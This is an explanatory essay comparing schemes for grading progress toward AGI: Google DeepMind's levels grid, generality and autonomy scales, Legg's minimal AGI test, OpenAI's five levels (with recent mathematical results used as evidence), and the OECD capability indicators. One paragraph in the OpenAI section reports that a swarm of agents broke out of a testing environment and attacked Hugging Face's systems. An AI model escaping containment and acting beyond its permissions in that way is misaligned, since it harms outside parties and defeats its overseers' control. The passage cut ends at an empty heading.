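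Morris and colleagues also matched other people's definitions of AGI to their levels. They placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Emerging AGI, an early definition of Legg's at Competent AGI, and the one in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional AGI, so "AGI" can mean Level 1, 2 or 4 depending on whose definition is used. The name "Emerging AGI" could describe either a weak kind of AGI or something on its way to becoming AGI, and only Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition supports the first reading.

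### Levels 0 and 1

Level 0 is for systems that are not AI, however well they perform. A calculator is at Level 0, although it multiplies twelve-digit numbers faster and more accurately than anyone alive. On performance alone it would be Superhuman, like the chess program Stockfish. Amazon Mechanical Turk is also at Level 0, because people do the work. It is a website where companies pay people to do small online jobs, such as labelling pictures, and it can handle almost anything that a person can do on a screen.

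Level 0 is therefore defined by how systems work, which the first of the six principles rules out for AGI. This does little harm in practice, since nobody is likely to mistake a calculator for an early AGI. But it means that moving from Level 0 to Level 1 is not an improvement in ability. For example, a company that replaced its Mechanical Turk workers with a 2023 chatbot would often have got worse results.

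SHRDLU, the main narrow example at Level 1, was a conversational system that Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970. Users could type instructions to move coloured blocks on a simulated table, then ask where a block was or why the program had moved it, but it could discuss nothing else. The grid does not include ELIZA, which would presumably belong in the same cell because it was also a simple rule-based program.

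Conversational systems appear in three cells of the grid. SHRDLU is Emerging Narrow AI, Siri and Alexa are Competent Narrow AI, and ChatGPT is Emerging AGI. Siri has a higher level number than ChatGPT, though few people would call it more capable, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. ChatGPT is in the general column because it can also write essays, draft code, translate and summarise. Users ask for these things through conversation, but a system with the same range and no chat window would get the same grade, so if chatbots are a milestone on this scale, it is because of their generality.

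### The unskilled human

From Level 2 upwards, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would judge English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English. At Level 1, they compare the system with an "unskilled human", who may be unable to do the task at all.

Translation from Finnish, which fewer than one person in a thousand speaks, shows how low this can set the bar. Suppose translations into English are marked out of 100. Someone with no Finnish might recognise a few names and borrowed words and score 2, while the median person who knows both languages scores 80. A program that scores 3 would be at Level 1, and so would one that scores 79. Even a program that looked up one word in ten and left the rest in Finnish would probably be Emerging. If Expert begins at 92, Level 2 covers twelve marks and Level 1 covers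 almost eighty.

As with Finnish, people without training score close to nothing at much skilled work, such as drafting a contract, writing a computer program or interpreting a blood test. An LLM trained on text about all these subjects needs only a little knowledge of each to do better. This helps explain how the chatbots of 2023 could reach Level 1 across a wide range of tasks while still making serious mistakes in most of them.

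The bar is much higher for tasks that nearly everybody can do. Almost any adult can find the right button on an unfamiliar website, so an unskilled human does this about as well as a skilled one, and Levels 1 and 2 nearly coincide. AI systems have often failed at such tasks. *Do we already have AGI?* (Todd, early 2026) listed several at which the best models were still worse than almost all humans, including simple web navigation, organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while somebody tries to cheat it, and judging how confident to be in a statement. Those models would not have reached even Level 1 on these tasks, but they could still be Emerging AGI overall because that level depends on how they do at most tasks, not at their worst ones.

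An AI system that did worse than an unskilled human at most tasks would have no level, because Level 0 is for things that are not AI. GPT-2, the 2019 forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, might be one, since Todd suggests it as an example of a general but weak system. If so, general AI existed before any system reached the grid's lowest level for it.

"Unskilled human" is also ambiguous. It could mean a person who lacks the particular skill, as in the Finnish example, or an ordinary adult with no special training. The second meaning would make Level 1 considerably harder to reach in everyday tasks. In an English essay test, for example, an AI would be compared with an ordinary adult in an English-speaking country, who can write a passable letter, rather than with someone who cannot write English. An assessor would have to choose one meaning before applying the threshold.

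Reference groups are easy to mix up even at the higher levels. Expert means the 90th percentile of adults who have the skill. Morris and colleagues give that rating to Dall-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. Most people cannot draw well, so this comparison supports a Level 1 rating, though Dall-E 2 may still deserve Expert.

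### How many tasks make "most"?

Morris and colleagues define a Competent AGI as one that reaches the median of skilled adults on "most" cognitive tasks. On a benchmark of ten tasks, a system that is Competent on six and Emerging on four would be a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if it means nine out of ten.

Morris and colleagues do not specify the share of tasks required. In discussing how to test for AGI, they expect it to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100 per cent, because individual people are not consistent across all tasks either. They hesitate to set a rule such as 90 per cent. A very high percentage is a stricter standard than "most" in its usual sense, and the system in the example meets only the weaker standard.

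Even with a fixed percentage, the result would depend on how the benchmark divides up the tasks. Suppose one of the four weak tasks is mathematics, and a second assessor splits it into algebra, geometry and statistics. The system is Emerging at all three, so it is now Competent on six of twelve tasks, which is no longer more than half. It drops a level although its abilities have not changed. An assessor who split essay writing into several tasks could raise it again.

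Morris and colleagues also leave open whether a system must always pass certain tests, such as those for metacognition. If learning a new skill were required and was one of the four weak tasks, the system would be Emerging even under a bare majority rule.

None of this affected the ratings in 2023, when the leading models fell short of Competent at most tasks on any reading, but it matters once a system is strong at more than half of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification and that there is no set procedure for revising the levels. It also points out that the choice of tests and any certification remain tied to Google DeepMind, which makes some of the systems in the grid, though it does not take this as evidence that the "Emerging" ratings were strategic.

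Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark because they thought that many organisations and disciplines should help choose the tasks, and that nobody could list everything a general intelligence might do. They wanted a "living benchmark", to which testers would keep adding tasks. That would make it harder for developers to train a model for the test, but a system's level might fall as the benchmark grew.

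Morris and colleagues also leave unsettled how much help a system should get during a test. Users of Dall-E 2 often struggled to write prompts that produced good pictures, so they suggest that a system capable of Expert work might be only Competent in ordinary use. Their principles favour potential over deployment, which would make the system Expert, but they conclude from the example that benchmarks should approximate performance in deployment. The same problem applies to GPT-4.5's Turing test results, which depended heavily on the persona prompt.

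### Does a chatbot belong in the general column?

Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality and would test three kinds. The first is learning new skills, which a general system needs because no developer can prepare it for every use. The second is knowing when to ask for help, which requires a system to predict how well it will do at a task and judge afterwards how well it did. The third is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want, though some psychologists class this as a social ability.

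Given a few examples of an unfamiliar format, ChatGPT could often produce more in the same style, but it kept what it had picked up only while the examples remained in the transcript. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg named learning over an extended period as a weakness of current AI, comparing it with an untrained person who keeps improving for months in a new job. The chatbots of 2023 qualified for the general column if this kind of learning was one task among many, or if copying a pattern from a few examples was enough, but they did not clearly qualify if it was a prerequisite.

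This choice is difficult because a system that is neither narrow nor fully general still has to go in one of only two columns. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees. They argue that we need to know how general a system is to reasonably forecast its effects, and they propose five grades plus a null value.

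| Grade | What the system can do | Systems they rate |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
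| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

This is a fair objection to the grid. A detector of abusive comments does one job, while Siri can set a timer, send a message and report the weather, yet both are rated Competent Narrow AI. The objection applies less to the underlying idea. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and that range can be any size, but their grid reduces it to two columns.

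The grades suit the chatbots of 2023 better than either column did. A grade of G.3 means that ChatGPT is far more general than a Go program but has not mastered most of what people can do, so nobody has to decide whether it is simply "general". The grades also make its distance from AGI clearer than the phrase "Emerging AGI" does, because ChatGPT still has two grades to go.

But five grades do not remove the difficulties with the grid. G.4 requires a "majority" of domains, so a system's grade still depends on how someone divides human thought into domains. The descriptions also use words such as "mastery" and "successfully" without saying how good a system has to be, so performance affects a scale that was meant to measure only range. The grades are also still broad. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, are both at G.3, although only the newer model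 could operate a web browser and carry out long sequences of actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record the difference on three other scales, for autonomy, effects on the world and the complexity of a system's goals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one grade higher on each.

### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues also leave autonomy out of the grid. They describe it in a second table, which lists ways people and AI can divide work and the capabilities that would probably make each one practical.

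| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1, Tool | A person controls the task and AI does minor parts | Revising text with a grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2, Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents with an LLM | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
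| 3, Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4, Expert | AI leads, while a person guides it or does parts | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5, Agent | AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that needs no supervision | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can choose lower ones. Someone with a perfect self-driving car might still drive for pleasure or to teach a learner. Similarly, Morris and colleagues think a developer could build an AGI and decide not to let it act on its own.

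In ordinary use, a chatbot is a consultant because it responds only when asked a question. It can also be a collaborator (Level 3), since the paper gives social conversation with AI characters as an example of that level and says Emerging AGI might be enough for it. The risks differ, because people may trust a consultant too much or become emotionally attached to a collaborator.

Keeping autonomy separate helps clarify whether a scheme rates a model or its packaging. The grid rates what the system can do, and the autonomy table describes what people let it do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the scheme highly for making this distinction explicit. A system that only answered questions could still rate as Expert AGI or higher in the grid, although OpenAI's charter would not count it as AGI.

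In this table, "agent" means Level 5 AI, which works without continuous human oversight and consults somebody when necessary. Most products that companies call agents do much less. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its tools at the third of their own five levels of autonomy, where a system does most tasks by itself but relies on a person for critical decisions.

### Minimal AGI

Legg's own scale starts much higher than the grid, at "minimal AGI", which must be able to do at least the cognitive things that people can typically do. On the Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, he said "We're not there yet" and guessed that it would take about two years, though perhaps one or five. The Decoder reports that he gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2028. He had helped to write the scheme that classified chatbots as Emerging AGI two years before the podcast, but he still did not consider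 them even minimal AGI. In his usage, "Emerging AGI" therefore has to mean a precursor of AGI.

On the Google DeepMind podcast, Legg said that if his bar for AGI were lower, an AI could qualify while failing at things we expect of anyone. If it were much higher, many people would fail to meet it, although we think of people as having general intelligence.

Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. In the first, the system attempts a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which researchers know how well people typically do. A single failure disqualifies it. In the second, a team spends a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot, and may examine the system's inner workings to find one. The system fails if the team finds such a task, but if months of searching turn up none, Legg would accept the system as AGI for most practical purposes.

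If a system must reach the typical human standard on every task, there is no need to argue over what counts as "most". In the ten-task example, a system would fail if it fell below that standard on one task, however well it did on the other nine. Legg's examples of such weaknesses in 2025 included working out which of two cars in a picture is bigger when one is further away, and counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

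Few individual people could pass such a severe test, because a hostile team with two months could surely find some ordinary task that a particular person does badly. Legg could reply that an isolated weakness in a person is weak evidence about their other abilities, whereas a strange failure in a machine is often a sign of others. His definition also still contains the vague word "typically". Somebody has to decide how common an ability must be before the test includes it, since nearly everyone can recognise a face but fewer people can add two fractions.

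Morris and colleagues match Legg's early definition to Competent AGI, but minimal AGI is a different standard. A typical person cannot translate Finnish, so minimal AGI does not have to either. Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, which presumably include a good deal of specialised work. A system with all of an ordinary person's abilities but no professional skills could therefore be minimal AGI without being Competent. A system that outperformed the median lawyer, programmer and translator but could not count lines in a diagram could be Competent without being minimal AGI. AI development has been much closer to this second case.

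### Has any model reached Competent?

Neither the paper's authors nor Google DeepMind seems to have announced that any model has reached Competent AGI. Todd notes that even the paper's 2025 update puts AI at Emerging. This is weak evidence about the models of 2025, let alone those of late 2026, because the revised text still dates its judgement of the leading models to September 2023. The revision changed a label but didn't rate any newer systems.

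Recent statements from Google DeepMind use stricter standards for AGI than Level 2. In September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI with Legg as one of its directors. The institute's opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and acknowledges that current systems still fail at some basic tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to declare AGI achieved. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with him, expects AGI in two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). These statements do not rule out a Competent rating for current systems, because a system could lack some of the brain's capabilities and still match the median skilled adult at most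 tasks.

Outside assessments are also cautious, though some come close to Level 2. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Bauschard (2026) called the model "Proto-AGI" in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, arguing that public evidence showed great progress in using computers and learning quickly but not human-level ability across the full range of real life. "Proto-AGI" is a judgment about AGI as a whole, not a level in DeepMind's grid.

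*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) applied a standard much closer to Competent. An AI must be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This standard is easier to meet than a test of all cognitive tasks because it leaves out dealing with other people, but harder because it compares the AI with experts. In November 2026, Mollick judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met it. The model often worked at an expert's level, and its remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations, but it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

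On that description, Fable 5.2 might well be a Competent AGI if a bare majority of tasks is enough, but it probably is not if the share has to be very high. Rating it would require the benchmark that Morris and colleagues left for later. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) has since proposed testing cognitive abilities separately.

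## OpenAI's five levels: chatbots as the first step

OpenAI's scale also has chatbots at the bottom. Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging because they did most tasks badly by the standards of skilled adults, whereas OpenAI sorts systems by the kind of thing they do. Its five levels are Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations, and chatbots are at Level 1 because what they do is hold conversations.

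OpenAI does not seem to have published a full account of the scale. Executives presented it to employees at a meeting in July 2024, and a spokesperson described it to Bloomberg, whose report appears in NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving*. Bloomberg also reproduced an internal document that describes each level in a few words, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* quotes that document. Later that month, the company posted on X that the levels were "a work in progress" and that it would "share more soon", according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the levels at more length in an interview, Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024).

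| Level | Internal document | Bloomberg's report | Altman, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | The kind of AI available in 2024 that can converse | "These chatbots" |
| 2, Reasoners | "Human-level problem-solving" | Solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools | Reached with OpenAI's model o1 |
| 3, Agents | "Systems that can take actions" | Spends several days acting on a user's behalf | Does longer tasks and asks people for help when it needs to |
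| 4, Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Comes up with new innovations | Like a scientist, investigates something poorly understood until it works it out |
| 5, Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The same | Does Level 4 work on the scale of a whole company |

The wordings set quite different standards, especially at Level 4. A program that finds relevant patents for a chemist aids in invention but does not come up with anything new. Only Bloomberg's version includes a human reference group, and only for Level 2. Level 5 compares the system with an organisation, which could be a corner shop or an airline. Axios warned at the time that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI.

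### "AI with conversational language"

The definition of Level 1 includes no test, reference group or permitted error rate. Taken literally, it covers ELIZA (1966), SHRDLU, Siri and ChatGPT. OpenAI's executives obviously had ChatGPT in mind, since they told employees that the company was at Level 1, but an assessor would have to infer this from their statement because the definition does not distinguish ChatGPT from the other three systems.

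Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter of no more than 100 words to a landlord about a broken boiler. A useful letter requires some knowledge of tenants' rights and accurate details. The chatbot also has to remember from ten messages earlier that the landlord is the tenant's uncle, which affects the tone, and keep to the word limit. The description of Level 1 doesn't mention the knowledge, accuracy, memory or ability to follow instructions that this task requires. ELIZA and a 2024 chatbot both converse in ordinary language, but ELIZA would fail on every count and the 2024 chatbot would probably do well.

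Level 1 therefore covers nearly sixty years of conversational systems, including most of the progress that made chatbots useful. It also does not reflect abilities other than conversation. OpenAI placed itself at Level 1 in 2024, although GPT-4 could write programs, translate documents and pass professional exams.

OpenAI's scale has no Level 0. Google DeepMind's grid includes calculators and chess programs, but on OpenAI's scale a system that cannot converse is either below the lowest level or, if the levels need not be reached in order, at a higher one.

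### Does each level need the one below?

In the Y Combinator interview, Altman called the levels OpenAI's "best guess roughly of the order of things", which is a forecast of the order in which the systems would appear. The word "level" suggests the stronger claim that an Innovator can do everything an Agent can, and that an Agent can do everything a Chatbot can.

Several well-known systems contradict the stronger claim. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with a move so unusual that commentators at first took it for a mistake. AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists use its predictions to design drugs, and two of its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold can therefore "aid in invention" even though it cannot hold a conversation.

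OpenAI has built such systems too. In a clip from the company's October 2024 developer conference, included in the video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024), Altman said its robotic hand and its bot for the video game Dota did some things but were clearly not AGI. Both took actions, so they fit the internal document's description of Level 3, but neither could chat.

OpenAI could reply that the scale is only for general systems, and that AlphaFold and the Dota bot are narrow. This reading is reasonable, but it would make the scale depend heavily on generality, which none of the published wordings mention.

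The order isn't fixed for people either. A plumber can plan and finish a week's work without solving problems at doctoral level, and a family restaurant is a working organisation even if nobody in it has ever invented anything. We can easily imagine an AI that is an Agent but not a Reasoner, or one that could run a restaurant but not make a discovery. Other levels might be hard to separate. Solving a long problem involves trying something, checking the result and changing the plan, which is also how an agent works. An AI organisation might be little more than many copies of a good agent.

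The order has done better as a forecast about LLMs. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, widely used agents in 2025 and major mathematical discoveries in 2026. However, OpenAI deserves only limited credit for predicting Level 2, because it already had a good idea of what it would release next. At the July 2024 meeting, its leaders also demonstrated a project based on GPT-4 that they thought showed new reasoning skills, and Axios notes that Reuters had just reported on a secret reasoning project called Strawberry.

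### From chatbots to reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. An ordinary chatbot commits to the opening words of its answer before working anything out. A reasoning model first writes out its working at length, called a chain of thought, and then bases its answer on it. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers they can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely, so the model learns to split a problem into parts, check its steps and start again after a mistake.

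A reasoning model is still an LLM, and people usually talk to it in the same chat window. So developers moved from Level 1 to Level 2 by changing how they trained the model and how much text it could write before replying.

Altman told the October conference that OpenAI had "clearly got to level two" with o1. The video gives mixed evidence for this claim. Its presenter reports that o1 did extremely well on the American law school admissions test, but that the preview version scored only 7.7 per cent on SciCode, a set of 80 programming problems taken from scientific research. That score hardly counts against Level 2, since the problems are far from basic and most people with doctorates would fail those outside their own field. The models' weaker performance than people on SimpleBench, the presenter's own benchmark, is more relevant.

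The presenter proposes a different test, which asks whether it is easier to write a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult fails, or one that the adult solves and o1 fails. He thinks the first had become easier. If so, o1 was ahead of an educated adult on more kinds of problem than it was behind, which is one sensible meaning of "human-level". But someone who thinks a human-level reasoner should not fail problems that most people find simple would conclude that o1 was not human-level. OpenAI's definition does not cover systems with such uneven abilities, so it is compatible with either reading.

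### From reasoning models to agents

To turn an LLM into an agent, developers connect it to software that carries out its commands. The model writes a command to open a web page or run a program, for example, and the software executes it and adds the result to the transcript. The model then reads the result and writes the next command, repeating this until the task is finished. Reasoning models are better suited to this than earlier chatbots because they have learned to detect when a step has failed.

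At an event in September 2024, Altman said that moving from Level 1 to Level 2 had taken a while but that Level 2 would soon lead to Level 3, McKay reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was more cautious and thought reliable agents would have to wait for GPT-6, The Decoder reported in the summer of 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicked and typed in a web browser and so met the simplest wording of Level 3, "systems that can take actions".

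Reliability is much harder, because errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 20-step task without error only 36 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent per step, it will do so 99.8 per cent of the time. The video's presenter was thinking of that sort of accuracy when he said he would not trust an o1 agent with his credit card.

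*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports company figures showing that, by September 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But a person still had to step in at least once during most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Whether these agents count as Level 3 depends on how the level is worded. Altman's version allows an agent to ask for help, but a person may also have stepped in after noticing an error the agent had missed. Bloomberg's version requires several days of work on a user's behalf, and agents that often needed correcting within a working day probably did not meet that standard in general, even if they sometimes did.

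None of the versions requires an agent to stay within its instructions. According to Kahn, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking actions, but not on anyone's behalf. Axios had pointed out two years earlier that the levels did not address the possibility of AI acting on its own initiative.

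### Two mathematical results as a test of Level 4

Altman at first thought that Level 4 would be much harder to reach than Level 3 and would need new ideas, but he told Y Combinator that demonstrations with o1 had changed his mind. At a programming contest, a start-up connected the model to its engineering design software and had it improve a wing section step by step, from a shape that would not fly to one with competitive lift. His interviewer said that this sounded like Level 4. If so, a model that OpenAI rated at Level 2 had helped to invent something before the company had reached Level 3.

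A clearer candidate came in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about distances between points. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. By rescaling the grid, Erdős got *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. As *n* increases, log log *n* grows without limit, though very slowly, so the exponent approaches 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the best possible arrangement also approaches 1.

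The model proved that it is not. For infinitely many values of *n*, it constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Because δ does not shrink as *n* grows, the new arrangements eventually beat Erdős's grid by any given factor. Mathematicians have known since 1984 that the exponent cannot exceed 4/3, which is still well above 1.014.

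OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a system to search for proofs. Staff gave it a collection of Erdős's problems, and it solved this one with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof the first autonomous AI result that he found "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote a companion paper, gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof taught mathematicians something new about the problem.

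The proof easily meets the internal document's standard for Level 4, and also meets Bloomberg's, because the model found a new construction that people had missed for eighty years. It only partly fits Altman's comparison with a scientist, because a scientist also decides which questions deserve attention. Here, Erdős supplied the question and OpenAI's staff chose to ask it. The company wrote that people still "choose the problems that matter".

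In September, a different OpenAI system solved a much more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about ninety years whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that they do, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents, running in parallel on an internal model, exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

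OpenAI's staff had a larger role this time. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it does not. After a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. They also used a coding agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed those ideas to the other groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

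The method's originality is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of the progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and adopted their approach. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution to the full problem followed a similar method, although the company says its model solved the problem without viscosity independently and by a quite different method. OpenAI also says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. The proof is correct either way, but if the central idea came from someone else, the result is better evidence of great technical skill than of invention. The May result is therefore the cleaner test of Level 4, even though the problem was less famous.

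The Navier–Stokes system also looks a little like Level 5. In 2024, Altman's interviewer suggested that several agents correcting one another would be a very small organisation, and 10,000 agents exchanging messages about one problem are a much better example. But humans chose the system's goals and moved its agents around. It also did only one kind of work, whereas most companies have to find customers, pay suppliers and deal with complaints.

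Both results come from mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. A computer can often decide whether a proof is valid. Even the wing section could be judged by measuring its lift. It may take years of trials to learn whether a new drug works, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that the same systems can innovate in medicine.

### Human-level AI or superintelligence?

Bloomberg presented OpenAI's levels as a way to track progress towards human-level problem-solving, but the scale's upper levels arguably describe superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence, roughly, as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in many very general areas. He says it could be a mind like a person's but much faster, a group of minds that together far surpass existing ones, or a mind that is much better at thinking.

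Each of these resembles one of OpenAI's levels. An AI that does the work of an organisation does more than any one person could. An Innovator that makes discoveries people have failed to make may think better than they do. Even a Reasoner that solves doctoral-level problems in many subjects within seconds is faster and better informed than anyone with a doctorate.

These comparisons overstate the levels, because OpenAI's wording could also describe systems that only equal what people already do, alone or together. People invent things every day without being superintelligent. An AI that matched a company would be more capable than each of the company's employees, but it would not greatly outperform existing groups of people. Solving basic problems quickly does not make a system generally intelligent.

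The criticism is more convincing when it combines the levels. LLMs already work much faster than people and have access to far more facts, and their owners can run thousands of copies. An LLM that could do a competent employee's job for weeks without help would have all these advantages from its first day. There might then be hardly any time between the first true Agent and a system beyond human ability, so AI might be at human level only briefly. OpenAI's agents of 2026 had passed that level unevenly. Some settled a ninety-year-old problem in under four days, while others needed a person's help with an afternoon's work.

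Altman wrote in early 2025, as quoted in Time, that OpenAI was beginning to aim "beyond" AGI, to superintelligence. But the scale does not show where AGI ends and superintelligence starts. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, complained that AGI appears nowhere on it and asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 4, Level 5 or a future Level 6.

A system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter before reaching Level 5, because it could outperform individual people at most paid jobs without being able to coordinate a whole company. The Decoder's matching of that definition to Level 5 is therefore not quite right. In remarks to Bloomberg that PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold* reproduces, Altman said in January 2025 that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", and that he hoped the levels would give a more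 specific idea of progress than a yes or no. If some people count even Level 1 as AGI, they disagree about where AGI falls on OpenAI's scale about as much as they do on Google DeepMind's, which matches rival definitions to Levels 1, 2 and 4.

Money may have been a reason for leaving AGI out. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft at the time, Microsoft had rights only to technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Goldman suggests that OpenAI had an interest in keeping its options open. The video's presenter wonders instead whether the contract led to such a demanding scale by giving somebody a reason to push AGI further away. But Microsoft was the one with that reason, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early. Neither Goldman nor the presenter has evidence of what the executives intended, and Altman's explanation, that people had come to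 mean too many different things by "AGI", is plausible on its own.

### Does OpenAI still use the levels?

Altman still spoke of "our five levels" in January 2025, but OpenAI does not seem to have announced reaching Level 3, 4 or 5 as he did with Level 2. The company did not mention the levels when it published either mathematical result, although Level 4 would have been an obvious description of both. The levels are also missing from *Built for broad benefit*, the company's plan of June 2026 (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). The plan divides OpenAI's history into three phases (research, products and now making advanced AI abundant) and sets three goals, one of which is to build an automated AI researcher. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI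 Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

OpenAI has not said that it dropped the scale, but it now measures its progress in other ways. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Kahn reports that the company considers this goal met, by its own metrics, and is aiming for a system that can set its own research questions by March 2028. These targets are vague about how good the research has to be, but they have dates, and they specify who chooses the questions, which none of the wordings of Level 4 did.

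## The OECD's capability indicators: keyword matching at the bottom, dialogue near the top

OpenAI puts conversation at the first of its five levels, whereas the OECD lists dialogue as a typical task for the fourth of five. The OECD drew up its scales to help governments judge how AI will affect schools and jobs. It has also run PISA, which tests 15-year-olds in many countries, for 25 years. In the blog post *From PISA to AI*, the team behind the scales says it hopes eventually to build "a PISA for AI".

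The OECD published its nine scales in June 2025 in a report called *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and other experts developed them over five years, and another 25 reviewed them. The OECD calls them a beta version and expects to revise them.

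### What the levels measure

Level 1 on each scale covers abilities that the OECD calls "long-solved and uncontroversially trivial" for AI. A system at Level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between follow the order in which AI has mastered abilities, or in which the experts expect it to. This can differ a lot from the order people would choose. On the creativity scale, winning a video game with an unexpected strategy is at Level 3 and a funny, personal wedding speech is at Level 4, although far more people could manage the speech.

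The best AI systems of November 2024 got a 2 or a 3 on all nine scales. The ratings are this uniform largely because the experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so current systems were bound to end up near the middle. Experts using the same method in 2005 might well have put keyword search at Level 2 or 3. Google DeepMind's grid avoids this problem because its thresholds depend on how well people perform, which changes much more slowly than AI.

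A system must show most aspects of a level "consistently and reliably" to receive it, so a system that meets four of a level's six requirements can receive that level. But elsewhere the OECD writes that AI at a given level can reproduce "all aspects" of the ability up to that point. By that standard, the same system would be a level lower. The two statements are compatible if "all aspects" refers to the best AI systems taken together and "most" to a single system, but this doesn't explain the language rating, which depends on LLMs alone. They get Level 3 without meeting all of its requirements.

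### The language scale

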